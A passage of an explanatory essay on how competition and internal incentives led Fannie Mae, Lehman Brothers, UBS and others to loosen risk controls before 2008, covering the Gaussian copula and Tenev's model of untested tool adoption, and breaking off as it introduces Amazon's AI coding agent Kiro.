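Fannie Mae soon changed its policy to match what it was already buying. In early 2006 the board approved a plan to "increase our penetration into subprime". When Enrico Dallavecchia arrived as chief risk officer that year, the chairman told senior staff that Dallavecchia had not been hired "to be a business dampener". By the end of 2006 the company had bought or guaranteed $310 billion of Alt-A loans, 12% of its single-family business, according to Inman (2007).

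Fannie Mae's fees are further evidence that it took more risk than its own assessment supported. It charged lenders a fee for guaranteeing payments on their mortgages, and used models to estimate what that fee should be. If the estimate were 0.40% a year and Fannie Mae charged 0.25%, it would give up $1.5 million a year on every $1 billion of loans. Mark Winer, who was responsible for modelling the fees, warned that the company was charging too little for the risk on Alt-A loans. He recalled that Robert Levin, a senior executive who had proposed the subprime plan, responded, "Can you show me why you think you're right and everyone else is wrong?"

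Levin had some reason to ask his question, because prices that many competitors accept may reflect information that one company's model lacks. Mudd told the Commission that the models were unreliable for many of these loans because there was so little history. But the competitors had little history either, so their willingness to accept low prices was weak evidence that the loans were safe. Todd Hempstead, who ran Fannie Mae's western region, gave a simpler explanation, that the low fees were meant to increase market share.

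Dallavecchia objected too, complaining to Mudd in a July 2007 email that management had told the board it had the will and the money to support more risk-taking while planning to cut his department's budget. Mudd replied that email was a poor place for venting and asked to see him in person. Dallavecchia later told the Commission that he had been tired and upset when he wrote the email, and that it was more extreme than his actual view. That weakens it as evidence, but he had already made much the same complaint to another executive, saying that Fannie Mae had "one of the weakest control processes" he had seen in his career.

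Fannie Mae's regulator noted the growing purchases of riskier loans in every examination report, but it kept describing the company's capital as adequate and never ordered the company to stop.

Fannie Mae lost $2.1 billion in 2007 and $58.7 billion in 2008, though the 2008 figure includes a large write-down of tax benefits as well as mortgage losses. In September 2008 its new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2008), found the company to be in an unsafe or unsound condition, and the government took control of it. The agency wrote that month that market share targets had led Fannie Mae to buy riskier products, "creating a conflict between prudent credit risk management and corporate business objectives".

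Fannie Mae would have lost less by keeping its standards than its managers feared. Mudd testified that the move to new kinds of mortgage had been "not a fad, but a growing and permanent change". If so, a company whose charter confined it to mortgages could not wait for the old market to return. But investors began to abandon the riskier mortgages in 2007, and that April Lund told the board that the disruption was a chance to regain market share. If Fannie Mae had kept its standards in 2005, it would have lost business for about two years, then faced much weaker competition and held fewer bad loans. Its managers could not have known when the market would collapse, but Lund had been right to ask whether the change would last.

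### Government housing goals as another explanation

Besides competition, Fannie Mae faced pressure from the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which required it to devote a set share of its purchases to mortgages for people on low and moderate incomes. That share rose from 50% in 2004 to 52% in 2005, the year of Lund's presentation, and to 56% by 2008.

Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the Inquiry Commission, blamed such policies for the decline in lending standards. He thought competition also contributed, but he meant competition for the lower-income borrowers whom government policy had pushed lenders to pursue. In his view, the market would have produced far fewer weak loans if the government had stayed out.

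Commission staff interviewed dozens of current and former Fannie Mae employees and regulators, and all but two said the goals were not the main reason the company bought riskier mortgages. The employees' testimony is persuasive partly because blaming the government would have been convenient for them. Fannie Mae's executives cited the goals, along with lost market share and demands from lenders and shareholders. Mudd told Commission staff that the company had at first assumed some of the riskier products would help it meet the goals, but that some made the goals harder to meet.

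Still, Levin acknowledged that Fannie Mae had bought some subprime mortgages and securities only to meet the goals. The goals rose just as market share was falling, so the timing alone is not enough to divide responsibility between them. Lund's presentation is more useful because it records that he expected the company to lose business, earnings and customers by holding back.

### A test across the mortgage market

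*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012) examined whether lenders generally followed looser rivals, which records from two companies can't show. It used the reports on loan applications that federal law requires most mortgage lenders to file, covering more than 50 million applications from 2000 to 2006. It compared denial rates across metropolitan areas, allowing for differences in house prices, securitisation and economic conditions.

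Lenders denied a smaller share of applications in areas where demand for credit had grown faster. In these areas they also gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income, which suggests that they had changed how they judged applicants and were not just seeing better ones.

Earlier versions of the study gave competition more prominence. In a February 2008 draft, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues reported that lending standards declined in an area because new, large lenders entered it. Lenders already in the area denied fewer applications as the newcomers arrived, which supports the idea that they were matching looser terms. In a 2009 working paper, they wrote more cautiously that entry "contributed" to the decline. The summary of the 2012 article focuses on growing demand and does not mention entry, so the entry result is not the study's central finding.

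Even a strong link between new lenders entering a market and looser lending would not prove that one caused the other. New lenders are likely to choose booming areas, where existing lenders might have relaxed their standards anyway. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues ran several tests to address this problem, but such tests can only weaken the objection, since nobody assigned new lenders to cities at random.

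Lenders may also have relaxed their standards for a reason other than fear of rivals. In a theory Dell'Ariccia developed earlier with Robert Marquez, banks screen applicants partly because other banks have already rejected some of them. During a boom, more applicants are new to the market, so a smaller share are other banks' rejects, and careful screening is worth less to each bank. Banks then lower their standards because doing so is profitable, without any bank exceeding its own risk tolerance, but the banking system as a whole can still become more fragile.

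Existing lenders may also have copied looser rivals because they took the rivals' results as evidence that the looser terms were safe. While house prices were rising, borrowers in trouble could often sell or refinance, so a looser rival's loans could look safe for a year or two. Denial rates would fall whether lenders feared losing customers, saw less value in screening or had become more optimistic. To tell these motives apart, we need records of what managers thought when they changed the rules, such as Lund's presentation and McMurray's warning to Sambol.

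## Lehman Brothers, UBS and the banks that held back

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, left an unusually full record of managers changing their own written risk limits. After it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, a court-appointed examiner and his team interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) found that senior managers regularly disregarded or overruled the firm's risk controls as they pursued growth.

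Lehman used to say it was in the "moving" business rather than the "storage" business, because it mostly bought mortgages and loans to sell them on. In 2006 it began to keep more assets for itself, mainly commercial property, buyout loans and stakes in companies. Its chief executive, Richard Fuld, believed that other banks were already making high profits this way and that Lehman was missing out. Lehman planned to increase revenue by 13% a year and its balance sheet, capital and risk by 15%.

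### How the firm-wide limit moved

Lehman expressed its "risk appetite" as a dollar figure, the amount it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. Every day, staff calculated the firm's risk and compared it with this limit. This kind of limit rises in a boom. If a firm expects to earn $5 billion and wants to keep at least $2 billion, it can risk losing $3 billion. If its forecast rises to $6 billion, it can risk losing $4 billion, even though its investments are no safer.

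| Date | Firm-wide limit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| During 2006 | $2.3 billion | Lehman begins holding more investments for itself |
| End of 2006 | $3.3 billion | The chief risk officer had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion |
| September 2007 | $3.5 billion | Lehman has just added its biggest property deal to its risk count |
| By December 2007 | $4.0 billion | Lehman has been over the limit for months |

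The first increase in the limit, of 43%, was nearly three times what the growth plan implied. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, wanted a smaller one. Lehman changed the formula to justify the new figure. The old formula would have produced a limit several hundred million dollars lower.

In May 2007 Lehman agreed to join in buying Archstone, a company with more than 88,000 apartments, for about $22 billion. Its commitment included about $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake that it hoped to sell to other investors within months. The deal was certain to take Lehman over its limit, but risk managers said they'd had little say in it. They then left Archstone out of the daily risk figure for almost three months, because their first attempts to measure its risk gave varying results that seemed unreasonable to them.

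The directors therefore received reassuring figures. In June the chief financial officer told them that Lehman's risk had averaged $2.6 billion over the quarter, against a limit of $3.3 billion. By then the daily figure was close to $3.3 billion even without counting Archstone. Management first told the board on 15 October how long the firm had been over the limit.

When Lehman finally counted Archstone in August, it was clearly over its risk limit. Antoncic was concerned that revenue was slowing, which under Lehman's own method was a reason to lower the limit, but Lehman raised it. Part of the later overshoot came from turbulent markets making existing investments riskier, not from new deals. But Lehman could have sold investments sooner, and it made no systematic effort to reduce its commercial property risk until the spring of 2008.

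Lehman had told the SEC, its supervisor, that the firm-wide limit was a "binding constraint" that it could not exceed "under any circumstances". In October 2007 SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over the limit it had just raised. The staff asked only whether the right people inside Lehman knew, according to Valukas's testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010).

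Lehman's stress tests, which estimated its losses in 13 or 14 imagined or historical crises, left out the investments it was expanding fastest. When Lehman designed the tests in about 2005, it excluded commercial property and private equity because it held little of either and neither traded freely. It didn't add them as its holdings grew. Until late 2007 it also left out buyout loans that it had promised but not yet made, apparently by mistake. In 2008 staff tried including the missing property and private equity investments, but nobody showed the results to senior management. One test showed a loss of $9.4 billion, including $7.4 billion from the investments previously left out. Another showed a loss of $13.4 billion, including $10.9 billion from those investments.

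### The limit that cost Lehman deals

Competition more clearly influenced another rule, Lehman's cap on how much it could commit to any one buyout loan. The cap depended partly on Lehman's equity, the money its shareholders had at stake, and Lehman had less equity than its competitors. If two banks each cap a single loan at 5% of equity, a bank with $100 billion of equity can lend $5 billion, while one with $20 billion can lend only $1 billion. If a private equity firm wants $3 billion from one lender, the smaller bank loses the deal even though it is no more cautious than its rival.

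In late 2006 Lehman's executives decided to stop enforcing the cap on potential losses because it had made the firm miss too many opportunities. Antoncic objected, partly because loan terms increasingly favoured the private equity firms. Alex Kirk, who ran the lending business, also wanted to keep the cap. Fuld and two other senior executives overruled them. By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the cap, some by a factor of six. On 24 of its largest deals it promised roughly $10 billion more than the cap would have allowed.

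Lehman faced the same pressure to provide bridge equity for buyouts. Private equity firms demanded it, and Lehman's investment bankers argued that the firm had to offer it to stay competitive. Several senior managers had reservations, but Lehman never set a limit on bridge equity. In April 2007 Kentaro Umezaki, head of strategy for the bond division, complained that the firm had debated for years whether it even had a limit on buyout lending.

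Objecting could put an executive's job at risk. Michael Gelband, who ran the bond division, had opposed several buyout loans, and Lehman replaced him in May 2007. Valukas concludes that this was partly because he hadn't pursued growth aggressively enough, though Fuld disputed this. Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, soon decided that the lending business was far too big. He thought he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld, and prepared his case with Kirk, who believed Gelband had lost his job partly because he opposed the loans.

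On 31 May Nagioff showed Fuld that the loans could lose $3.2 billion in a crisis. Fuld was surprised and worried, and by the end of June he and his colleagues had approved a plan to cut the commitments from $36 billion to $20 billion. But Lehman made another $25.4 billion of commitments before it stopped in August. Nagioff said it took time to "stop the machine" because Lehman was already negotiating many deals.

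Lehman therefore meets the test of a firm breaking its own written limits, and in buyout lending, competition from rivals was a recorded reason. It is less clear that Fuld took more risk than he himself thought wise. He was alarmed when he saw the possible losses, which suggests that he had not knowingly accepted them. Valukas told Congress that senior managers had exceeded the limits because they wrongly expected the deals to be profitable, and his examiner's report found no good legal claim against them over those decisions. Fuld tolerated more risk than Lehman's risk managers did, and his view prevailed.

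### Growing while rivals retreated

Lehman expanded in 2007 while the subprime market weakened and many competitors cut back, so copying rivals cannot explain its growth. Its managers saw a chance to overtake those competitors. They called their plan a "countercyclical growth strategy" and believed it had worked for Lehman in earlier downturns. In February 2007 a Lehman risk manager wrote that the firm was loosening its mortgage terms in some areas while the rest of the industry tightened. Lehman's net assets grew by 48%, or almost $128 billion, between the end of 2006 and early 2008.

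Lehman was still competing when it breached its risk limits, but it was driven by ambition rather than fear of falling behind. Either motive can lead a firm to breach a limit, but they call for different remedies. A promise that rivals would hold back might reassure a firm afraid of falling behind, but Lehman in 2007 saw its rivals' restraint as an opportunity.

### UBS tries to catch up

UBS, the Swiss bank, was behind its rivals when it entered mortgage securities. It wrote them down by $18.7 billion in 2007 and by about another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The Associated Press reported in *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008) that these were the largest write-downs any bank had reported at the time.

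That April UBS published an account for its shareholders of what had gone wrong. According to this account, outside consultants had compared the bank's bond business with those of leading competitors and found gaps in what it offered, including subprime mortgage securities. They recommended that UBS fill the gaps, but their review did not cover how much extra risk the bank could bear. The finance blog The Recapitulator (2008) expressed astonishment that nobody at the bank had resisted advice to join "an already crowded trade".

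This kind of comparison can mislead a bank even if every figure in it is right. It shows what competitors earn from a product today but not what they may lose on it later, so a product whose losses arrive late looks like something missing from the bank's own business. A bank that enters late is also likely to find thinner profits than the early entrants did, so it may have to take more risk to earn as much.

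UBS took much of that risk in the top slices of CDOs, the same kind of security that hurt Citigroup. Its CDO desk kept large amounts of them, believing they were very safe. UBS also launched an in-house investment business, Dillon Read Capital Management, in June 2006, and within six months people inside the bank were raising concerns about the business's performance.

BBC News' *UBS admits errors to shareholders* (2008) reported that the bank blamed weak risk control as well as its ambitious plans to increase revenue. The evidence that competition shaped its choices is good but less direct than Lehman's emails, because UBS wrote the account itself after the losses, when it was convenient to blame consultants and an over-ambitious plan. The comparison with rivals also doesn't show that managers took more risk than they wanted. They seem to have wanted what rivals had and to have thought it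 was safe.

### JPMorgan Chase and Toronto-Dominion

A presentation to Lehman's board in January 2008 named Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase as "notable exceptions" to the heavy losses among its competitors. JPMorgan, then one of the three biggest American banks, had built far fewer CDOs than the leaders in that business. *Fool's Gold* (2009), Gillian Tett's history of the credit derivatives market, says JPMorgan's bankers tried to work out how rivals were making money from CDOs of mortgage securities. They concluded that the returns would not cover the cost of protecting the bank against losses on the top slices. In late 2006 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told staff to cut the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages.

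JPMorgan lost fees by holding back, and its bond business trailed those of more aggressive rivals, which raised questions about its performance. It could bear this more easily than Lehman because it also earned money from branches, credit cards and processing payments. It also helped that Dimon had become chief executive only at the end of 2005, with a reputation for controlling costs and risk, so shareholders expected him to be cautious. Dimon's large shareholding is a less convincing explanation for the bank's restraint, since Fuld had one at Lehman too.

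JPMorgan resisted the rush into mortgage securities but remained a major lender for buyouts, the market that Citigroup's chief executive had called impossible to stay out of. It had to write down some of its buyout loans in 2007. Mortgage securities may have been easier to refuse because the bank had calculated that they weren't profitable, whereas refusing a buyout loan could mean losing a private equity client's other business.

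Toronto-Dominion, one of Canada's largest banks, decided in 2005 to leave much of its structured products business, which dealt in complicated securities and derivatives. Its chief executive, Ed Clark, said a bank's leaders should not rely on subordinates to understand what they could not understand themselves. Analysts criticised him for giving up profits that other banks were still making, and the market did not turn for about two years. When it did, the bank avoided most of the losses on American mortgage securities.

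Toronto-Dominion had a profitable retail bank to fall back on. Canadian law also prevented any single shareholder from holding more than 20% of the votes in a bank of its size, so a disappointing share price was less likely to lead to a hostile takeover. Canadian house prices fell only modestly and then recovered. Researchers cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributed this to tighter lending standards and to differences in regulation and in the structure of the financial system.

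Those protections were not enough by themselves, and the choices of each bank's leaders also mattered. Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce operated under the same laws and also had a large retail business, yet it lost billions of dollars on securities linked to American mortgages.

Toronto-Dominion and JPMorgan show that some banks could leave some risky businesses. They don't show that Lehman could have done so as easily, since it had no retail branches and depended much more on the markets it would have been leaving. The examples also suffer from survivorship bias. Toronto-Dominion and JPMorgan left late enough to be proved right fairly soon, but a bank that left mortgage securities in 2003 might have disappointed its shareholders for four years and lost its chief executive or its independence before anyone could see that it was right.

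### Whether insiders thought the risk was low

Many bankers may have taken these risks because they thought them small, not because competition pushed them to take more risk than they wanted. Lehman's managers believed that the subprime crisis would not spread to commercial property. Similarly, when Federal Reserve policymakers discussed housing during the boom, most agreed that "the probability of spillovers to financial institutions seemed moderate", according to a letter from the Fed's chairman quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

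Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested whether bad incentives explained banks' losses. For just under 100 American banks, they compared the chief executive's shares, options and bonuses in 2006 with the bank's performance from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake alongside shareholders did no better, and by some measures did worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and suffered very large losses, which suggests that they hadn't expected it.

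The finding is strong evidence against the idea that chief executives knew disaster was likely and cashed out, but weaker evidence against competitive pressure. A chief executive who makes a loan he thinks is a bad risk, because he fears that refusing it would drive away clients, may also keep his shares, as Prince did at Citigroup. He may expect the bank to lose more money by refusing the loan than by making it.

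*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) compares the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in the securitisation business with those of 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housing companies and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. Someone who expected house prices to collapse would have had good reason to sell, to rent or at least not to buy a second home. On average, the securitisation managers showed no such caution in 2004–06, and some groups of them bought more aggressively than the analysts and lawyers.

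That makes it hard to argue that most people in the business privately expected a crash. But a manager could be optimistic about house prices and still think a particular loan reckless, and managers at this level did not usually set their firms' limits. Their optimism may also have been partly informational herding, in which case competition raised the risk without leading anyone to take more risk than they thought wise.

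### Rescues and short-term pay

Banks may also have taken more risk because they expected the government to save them. At the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Too Big to Fail* (2010) hearing, the chairman listed rescues going back to Franklin National Bank in 1974 and asked whether expecting rescue had encouraged risk-taking. The combined assets of the five largest American banks also grew from $2.2 trillion in 1998 to $6.8 trillion in 2007, which made it harder to let one fail.

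Expected rescues probably mattered most to the people who lent to banks. If lenders think the government will repay them, they charge a risky bank less and watch it less closely. Shareholders and chief executives have less reason to feel safe, because a rescue can leave their shares nearly worthless. Lehman's behavior in 2007 also fits poorly with the theory that banks take the same risks so that the government will have to rescue them together, because Lehman was adding risks that others were shedding. In the emails and interviews about Lehman's limits, the reasons given for relaxing them were growth, clients and rivals. An expectation of rescue may still have influenced Lehman by letting it borrow more cheaply, even if nobody mentioned it.

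Pay is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did not do worse when their chief executives got more of their pay in cash bonuses or held more options. But executives can lose heavily on the shares they still hold after already cashing out large sums. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that Lehman's top five executives received about $1 billion from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008.

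Incentives below the top could also be badly designed. When Lehman made a buyout loan, the investment bankers who brought in the client received credit for half the income but bore none of the risk. The bond division got the other half and kept the loan on its books. Suppose a loan brings in $40 million and has an expected loss of $50 million. The firm should refuse it, but the investment bankers gain $20 million of credit while the bond division expects to lose $30 million. Because Fuld knew about the split, he discounted Gelband's warning about the loans, taking it for an internal fight over profits.

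This arrangement would have encouraged bad loans even without rivals, but competition made it more dangerous. Investment bankers could say, often correctly, that a client would go elsewhere, and the colleagues who bore the risk had to argue for losing the business.

### What is left for competition to explain

No study estimates how much of the blame belongs to competition rather than the other causes, but the records show where competition had the most influence. At Lehman, it helped start the move into "storage" in 2006 and was central to the decision to stop enforcing the cap on single loans. At UBS, it helped determine which products the bank entered. It explains much less of Lehman's decision to keep buying property in 2007, when following its rivals would have meant cutting back.

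Competition also explains more about buyout loans than about mortgage securities. Prince and Antoncic could both see the terms of buyout loans getting worse. With mortgage securities, mistaken confidence in the top-rated slices caused more of the damage at both UBS and Citigroup than competition did.

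## A mortgage-risk formula that banks kept using despite doubts

Citigroup and UBS's misplaced confidence in top-rated mortgage securities rested partly on the Gaussian copula, a formula that estimates how likely many loans are to default together. Some of the people who knew the formula best distrusted it before the crisis but used it anyway. They did so because their own banks' controls and bonus rules made any other formula hard to use, and fear of losing customers had little to do with their choice.

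### What the formula did

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two bonds to show why the link between defaults matters. Each bond has a 10% chance of default, and pays $1 if it survives and nothing if it doesn't. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim absorbs the first $1 of losses, so the senior claim fails only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, that happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, it happens 10% of the time, so the senior claim is no safer than either bond.

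Between those extremes, the senior claim's chance of failing is 1% + 9% × the correlation between the defaults, which comes to 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5. A bank that assumed no correlation would put the chance at 1%, less than a fifth of the true figure, even if it had judged each bond's risk correctly.

Real pools hold far more loans, and nobody can estimate separately the chance of every combination of defaults. The Gaussian copula gets round this by giving each borrower a random score from a bell curve. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which the modeller sets to match that borrower's own risk. In the version most common at investment banks, the score has two parts:

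score = √ρ × state of the economy + √(1 − ρ) × borrower's own luck

Here ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. When ρ is near 0, defaults are scattered because each score depends mostly on the borrower's own luck, but as ρ approaches 1, the scores increasingly rise and fall together. Changing ρ does not affect the average loss, but it greatly changes the chance of an enormous one. In a very large pool of loans that each have a 2% chance of default, the chance that more than 30% of them default is about 0.16% when ρ is 0.3 and about 2.1% when ρ is 0.8.

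*'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the formula's history. Between 1987 and 1991, the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek developed the first version used in finance. He had almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together, so he chose the most familiar mathematical form. About a decade later, David Li extended the approach to predict when borrowers would default as well as whether. He borrowed a technique that actuaries had used to model how one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying.

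### Why doubters kept using it

MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews with people in and around the market for these products, 29 of them from before the summer of 2007. The early interviews are the most useful, because people who spoke after the crisis had a reason to exaggerate their earlier doubts. Eight of the early interviews were with "quants", the mathematicians who build banks' models. Five of them gave an opinion of the formula, and four disliked it. The sample is small, but two of the four critics had made important contributions to the formula.

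All five pointed out that a pool of loans should have one value of ρ, but that quants had to enter a higher value for the top slice than for the middle ones to reproduce the slices' market prices. The quants were adjusting the formula to match prices it was supposed to explain.

Good alternatives to the formula appeared only in about 2005, and only one bank, a fairly small participant in the market, seems to have adopted one. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014), a companion article by MacKenzie and Spears, traces this to how banks controlled and paid their traders. Risk controllers almost always used the standard formula to check whether traders had hedged their positions with offsetting trades to limit losses. A trader with a better formula would have made different hedges, which the controllers would have seen as mistakes. The trader might also have lost money for years before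 being proved right, because other banks still set prices with the old formula.

Bonuses gave banks another reason to use the same formula as everyone else. If a bank sold a ten-year deal for $100 million and valued its obligations at $95 million, it could record the $5 million profit immediately or spread it over the ten years. Traders wanted it recorded immediately so that it would count toward their bonuses, since most would leave before the ten years ended. Auditors were more willing to allow this if the valuation came from the shared formula. One quant said that without those early profits, traders would leave for competitors. Citigroup's chief executive had feared the same about his own bankers.

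Banks also used a monthly service that asked them to price the same imaginary deals and showed them how their answers compared with other banks'. The easiest way to get a reassuring result was to use the standard formula with similar inputs. JPMorgan's quants had developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only a year later, because everyone else was using it.

The quants copied their peers against their own judgement. Banks had designed controls to prevent reckless trading, but the controls encouraged it because they measured prudence by the market's usual practice.

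### Where the largest losses came from

MacKenzie and Spears do not think the quants' use of the formula caused the banking collapse. The quants worked mostly on CDOs of company debt, which lost a lot of money but not enough to destroy a big bank. The catastrophic losses came from CDOs of mortgage securities. Other departments often built these and relied on rating agencies to judge the risk.

The agencies used simpler versions of the same formula. In *Credit Crisis and the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), MacKenzie reports that the two leading agencies, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, assumed a ρ of around 0.3 between securities backed by subprime mortgages. In about 2006, some specialists at one agency calculated ρ from the underlying mortgages out of curiosity and got about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they knew their method was crude and rating these CDOs wasn't their responsibility.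 One interviewee said that even a ρ of 0.5 would have made CDOs of the middle slices of mortgage securities unviable.

MacKenzie points out that 0.3 looked cautious when Standard & Poor's adopted it in 2001, so the agencies may not have chosen it to please the banks that paid them. One estimate, based on mortgage losses from 1995 to 2002, was only 0.06. But house prices rose almost continuously then, so the data contained little evidence of what would happen if prices fell nationwide.

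A bank that estimated the correlation between defaults correctly could still have been badly wrong about the mortgages if it misjudged how likely each was to default. Coval and colleagues simulated a CDO built from the middle slices of 40 other CDOs, much as banks built CDOs from slices of mortgage securities. The new CDO's middle slice started with the highest rating. Its expected payoff fell by 25% when they raised the correlation between defaults within each original pool from 0.2 to 0.6, and by half when they instead raised each bond's chance of default over five years from 5% to 10%.

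Many buyers and sellers did little checking of their own. They could download a rating agency's software and confirm that a planned CDO would get the ratings they wanted. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare because the firm had none.

### Tenev's explanation: too many users to punish

In *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (2025), Nicholas Tenev proposes an explanation that covers both this formula and generative AI. Tenev is an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank supervisor, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. The model has one firm with one manager and many employees, some of whom get access to a new tool. They can test it before using it, but testing takes effort, and the manager can't see who has done it. The manager expects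 users to produce more, so pays them a premium in advance. If the tool turns out to be bad, the manager can punish people only by replacing them. The first few replacements are cheap, but each further one costs more.

In an illustrative example of how this can go wrong, an employee produces 1 without the tool, 1.5 with a good tool and 0 with a bad one. The tool has a 90% chance of being good. A test takes effort worth 0.02 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The premium for using the tool is 0.1, and keeping the job is worth 1.

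Testing the tool costs the employee 0.02. It also leads the employee to reject the tool 18% of the time, which costs an average of 0.018 in lost premium, for a total of 0.038. But testing cuts the chance of failing with a bad tool from 10% to 1%. If the manager replaces a share γ of the employees who fail, testing reduces the risk of losing the job by 0.09γ. Testing is worthwhile only if 0.09γ is at least 0.038, so the manager must replace at least 42% of those who fail.

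The manager gains from testing too, because it adds 0.045 to each user's expected output. But 1% of the time, the tool is bad and the tests miss it. In Tenev's model, all the users then fail together, and the manager has to carry out the threat. Suppose replacing a share *x* of the whole staff costs 50*x*².

| Share of staff using the tool | Share of staff to replace if it fails | Expected gain from testing | Expected cost of carrying out the threat |
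|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.0225 | 0.0223 |
| 60% | 25% | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 80% | 34% | 0.036 | 0.057 |

The threat is worth making only until just over half the staff use the tool. After that, the manager drops it and nobody tests the tool, so expected output per user falls from 1.395 to 1.35. Even an employee who somehow learns that the tool is bad will keep using it, because they gain an extra 0.1 with no risk of dismissal.

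Tenev's main conclusion is that a tool can reduce output by becoming useful to too many people. In this example the reduction is small and temporary. An untested tool is still better on average than no tool, and the firm's total output passes its earlier peak once about 57% of staff use the tool. The bigger change is that the chance of every user failing at once rises from 1% to 10%.

The model includes no rival firms. The manager would like staff to test the tool, but can't afford to make them. A firm can therefore take more risk than its manager wants even without pressure from competitors. Tenev adds that the problem may increase competition, since employees who adopt a tool hastily may add to their firm's rush to be first.

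Tenev acknowledges that applying the model to AI is more speculative. One of his examples is a legal brief, written with generative AI, that cited nonexistent court opinions. He also suggests that a firm might do well with AI-written code, which it can test quickly, and then trust the same AI to summarise complex legal documents, where mistakes are harder to spot. Employees who accept AI-written code without reviewing it would fit Tenev's model even better.

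### How well the model fits

Nobody has tested Tenev's model on data, and it only partly fits the history of the Gaussian copula. It explains why people might keep using a formula they knew was flawed. But it predicts that nobody will examine the formula, and the quants had examined it. Their banks' risk controls also discouraged them from using anything else, which Tenev notes is a stronger pressure than his model assumes.

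The people who bought and built mortgage CDOs without a model of their own look more like the employees in Tenev's model, but they worked at many different firms, so no single manager could have threatened to replace them. Many people in finance lost their jobs in the crisis, which also seems to contradict a model in which large groups escape punishment. Tenev replies that those firms were shrinking, and that no employee could have changed the odds of a downturn by being more careful.

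MacKenzie and Spears would probably object to explaining the episode by incentives alone. They argue that even selfish traders have to work out what is in their interest, using methods learned from others in the market. The formula gave traders at different banks a common way to compare complicated deals, so it was useful to them even when they thought it was wrong.

The model's problem has a simple solution. Tenev concedes that if one employee could test the tool and tell the others before they chose, nobody else would need to test it. A large company could have a central team run the test. In the example, though, employees would still earn the premium for using a tool they knew was bad, so the company would also have to block the tool or stop paying the premium. A shared test also spreads its own errors. Credit ratings were a shared test for mortgage CDOs, and everyone who relied on them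 also relied on the agencies' figure of 0.3.

### Clawbacks, seniority and bonus caps

Where a shared test is impractical, Tenev suggests making employees bear more of the cost of failure. If employees' pay depended on what they produced, they would test the tool for their own benefit. When failures take years to appear, a firm can pay in shares or use clawbacks, which let it take back bonuses after bad results. In the example, taking back only the 0.1 premium would not persuade anyone to test. Employees would test only if they stood to lose at least 0.42 from a failure, more than four times the premium.

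Tenev's other remedy is to announce in advance who will be punished. He compares it to a police officer who can stop only one speeding car but always stops the first in any group. The leading driver slows down, which makes the next car the leader, and so on until nobody speeds. A firm could similarly promise to dismiss the most senior person in any group whose work fails. That person would test the tool, then the next most senior would have to, and the firm would need to threaten only one dismissal. This works only if employees know who else is using the tool and where they rank. It might also make senior staff avoid useful tools altogether.

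Tenev also argues that capping bonuses may backfire. In 2013 the European Union limited bankers' bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. If banks respond by raising salaries, less of an employee's pay depends on the work succeeding, and the firm has to rely more on the threat of dismissal. But this is an argument for bonuses that depend on lasting results. The traders who received bonuses upfront for a deal's expected profit over ten years had little more to lose if the deal later failed than if they had been paid a salary.

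Laboratory evidence on bonus caps is mixed. In an experiment with 253 people for the Bank of England, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that a cap reduced risk-taking when bonuses depended only on a person's own performance. The effect was much weaker when bonuses depended on doing better than others, so competition between colleagues can undo some of a cap's benefit. Participants also took less risk if they received a bonus only when their team avoided a loss. An earlier experiment by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019), found some evidence that a cap discouraged people from making an effort to find better projects. That is the closest support for Tenev's argument, though searching for a good project differs from testing a tool that everyone already uses.

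There is less evidence from actual bank pay. According to Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023), British banks appeared to raise fixed pay when the cap began to limit someone's bonus, so that person's total pay grew about as fast as that of colleagues the cap did not affect. Only about 4% of the relevant staff who received bonuses were close to the limit in a given year, and no study had clearly measured the cap's effect on how much risk individual bankers took.

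British regulators abolished the cap from 31 October 2023, as the Bank of England set out in the joint policy statement. The Financial Conduct Authority's *PS23/15* (2023) gives the growth of fixed pay as one reason and says the regulators wanted a larger share of pay to be subject to tools such as deferral and clawback.

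## Amazon's rollout of AI coding agents

Investigators looking into the banks could demand emails and question executives under oath. The evidence on Amazon's AI coding agents is thinner, consisting mostly of leaked documents, anonymous remarks by staff and the company's replies. It shows fairly clearly what went wrong, but not why Amazon was moving so fast.

Amazon both provides and deploys AI agents. In July 2025 it launched Kiro, an agent that writes and changes software. It sells Kiro to other companies and uses it inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, which rents out computing power and software.

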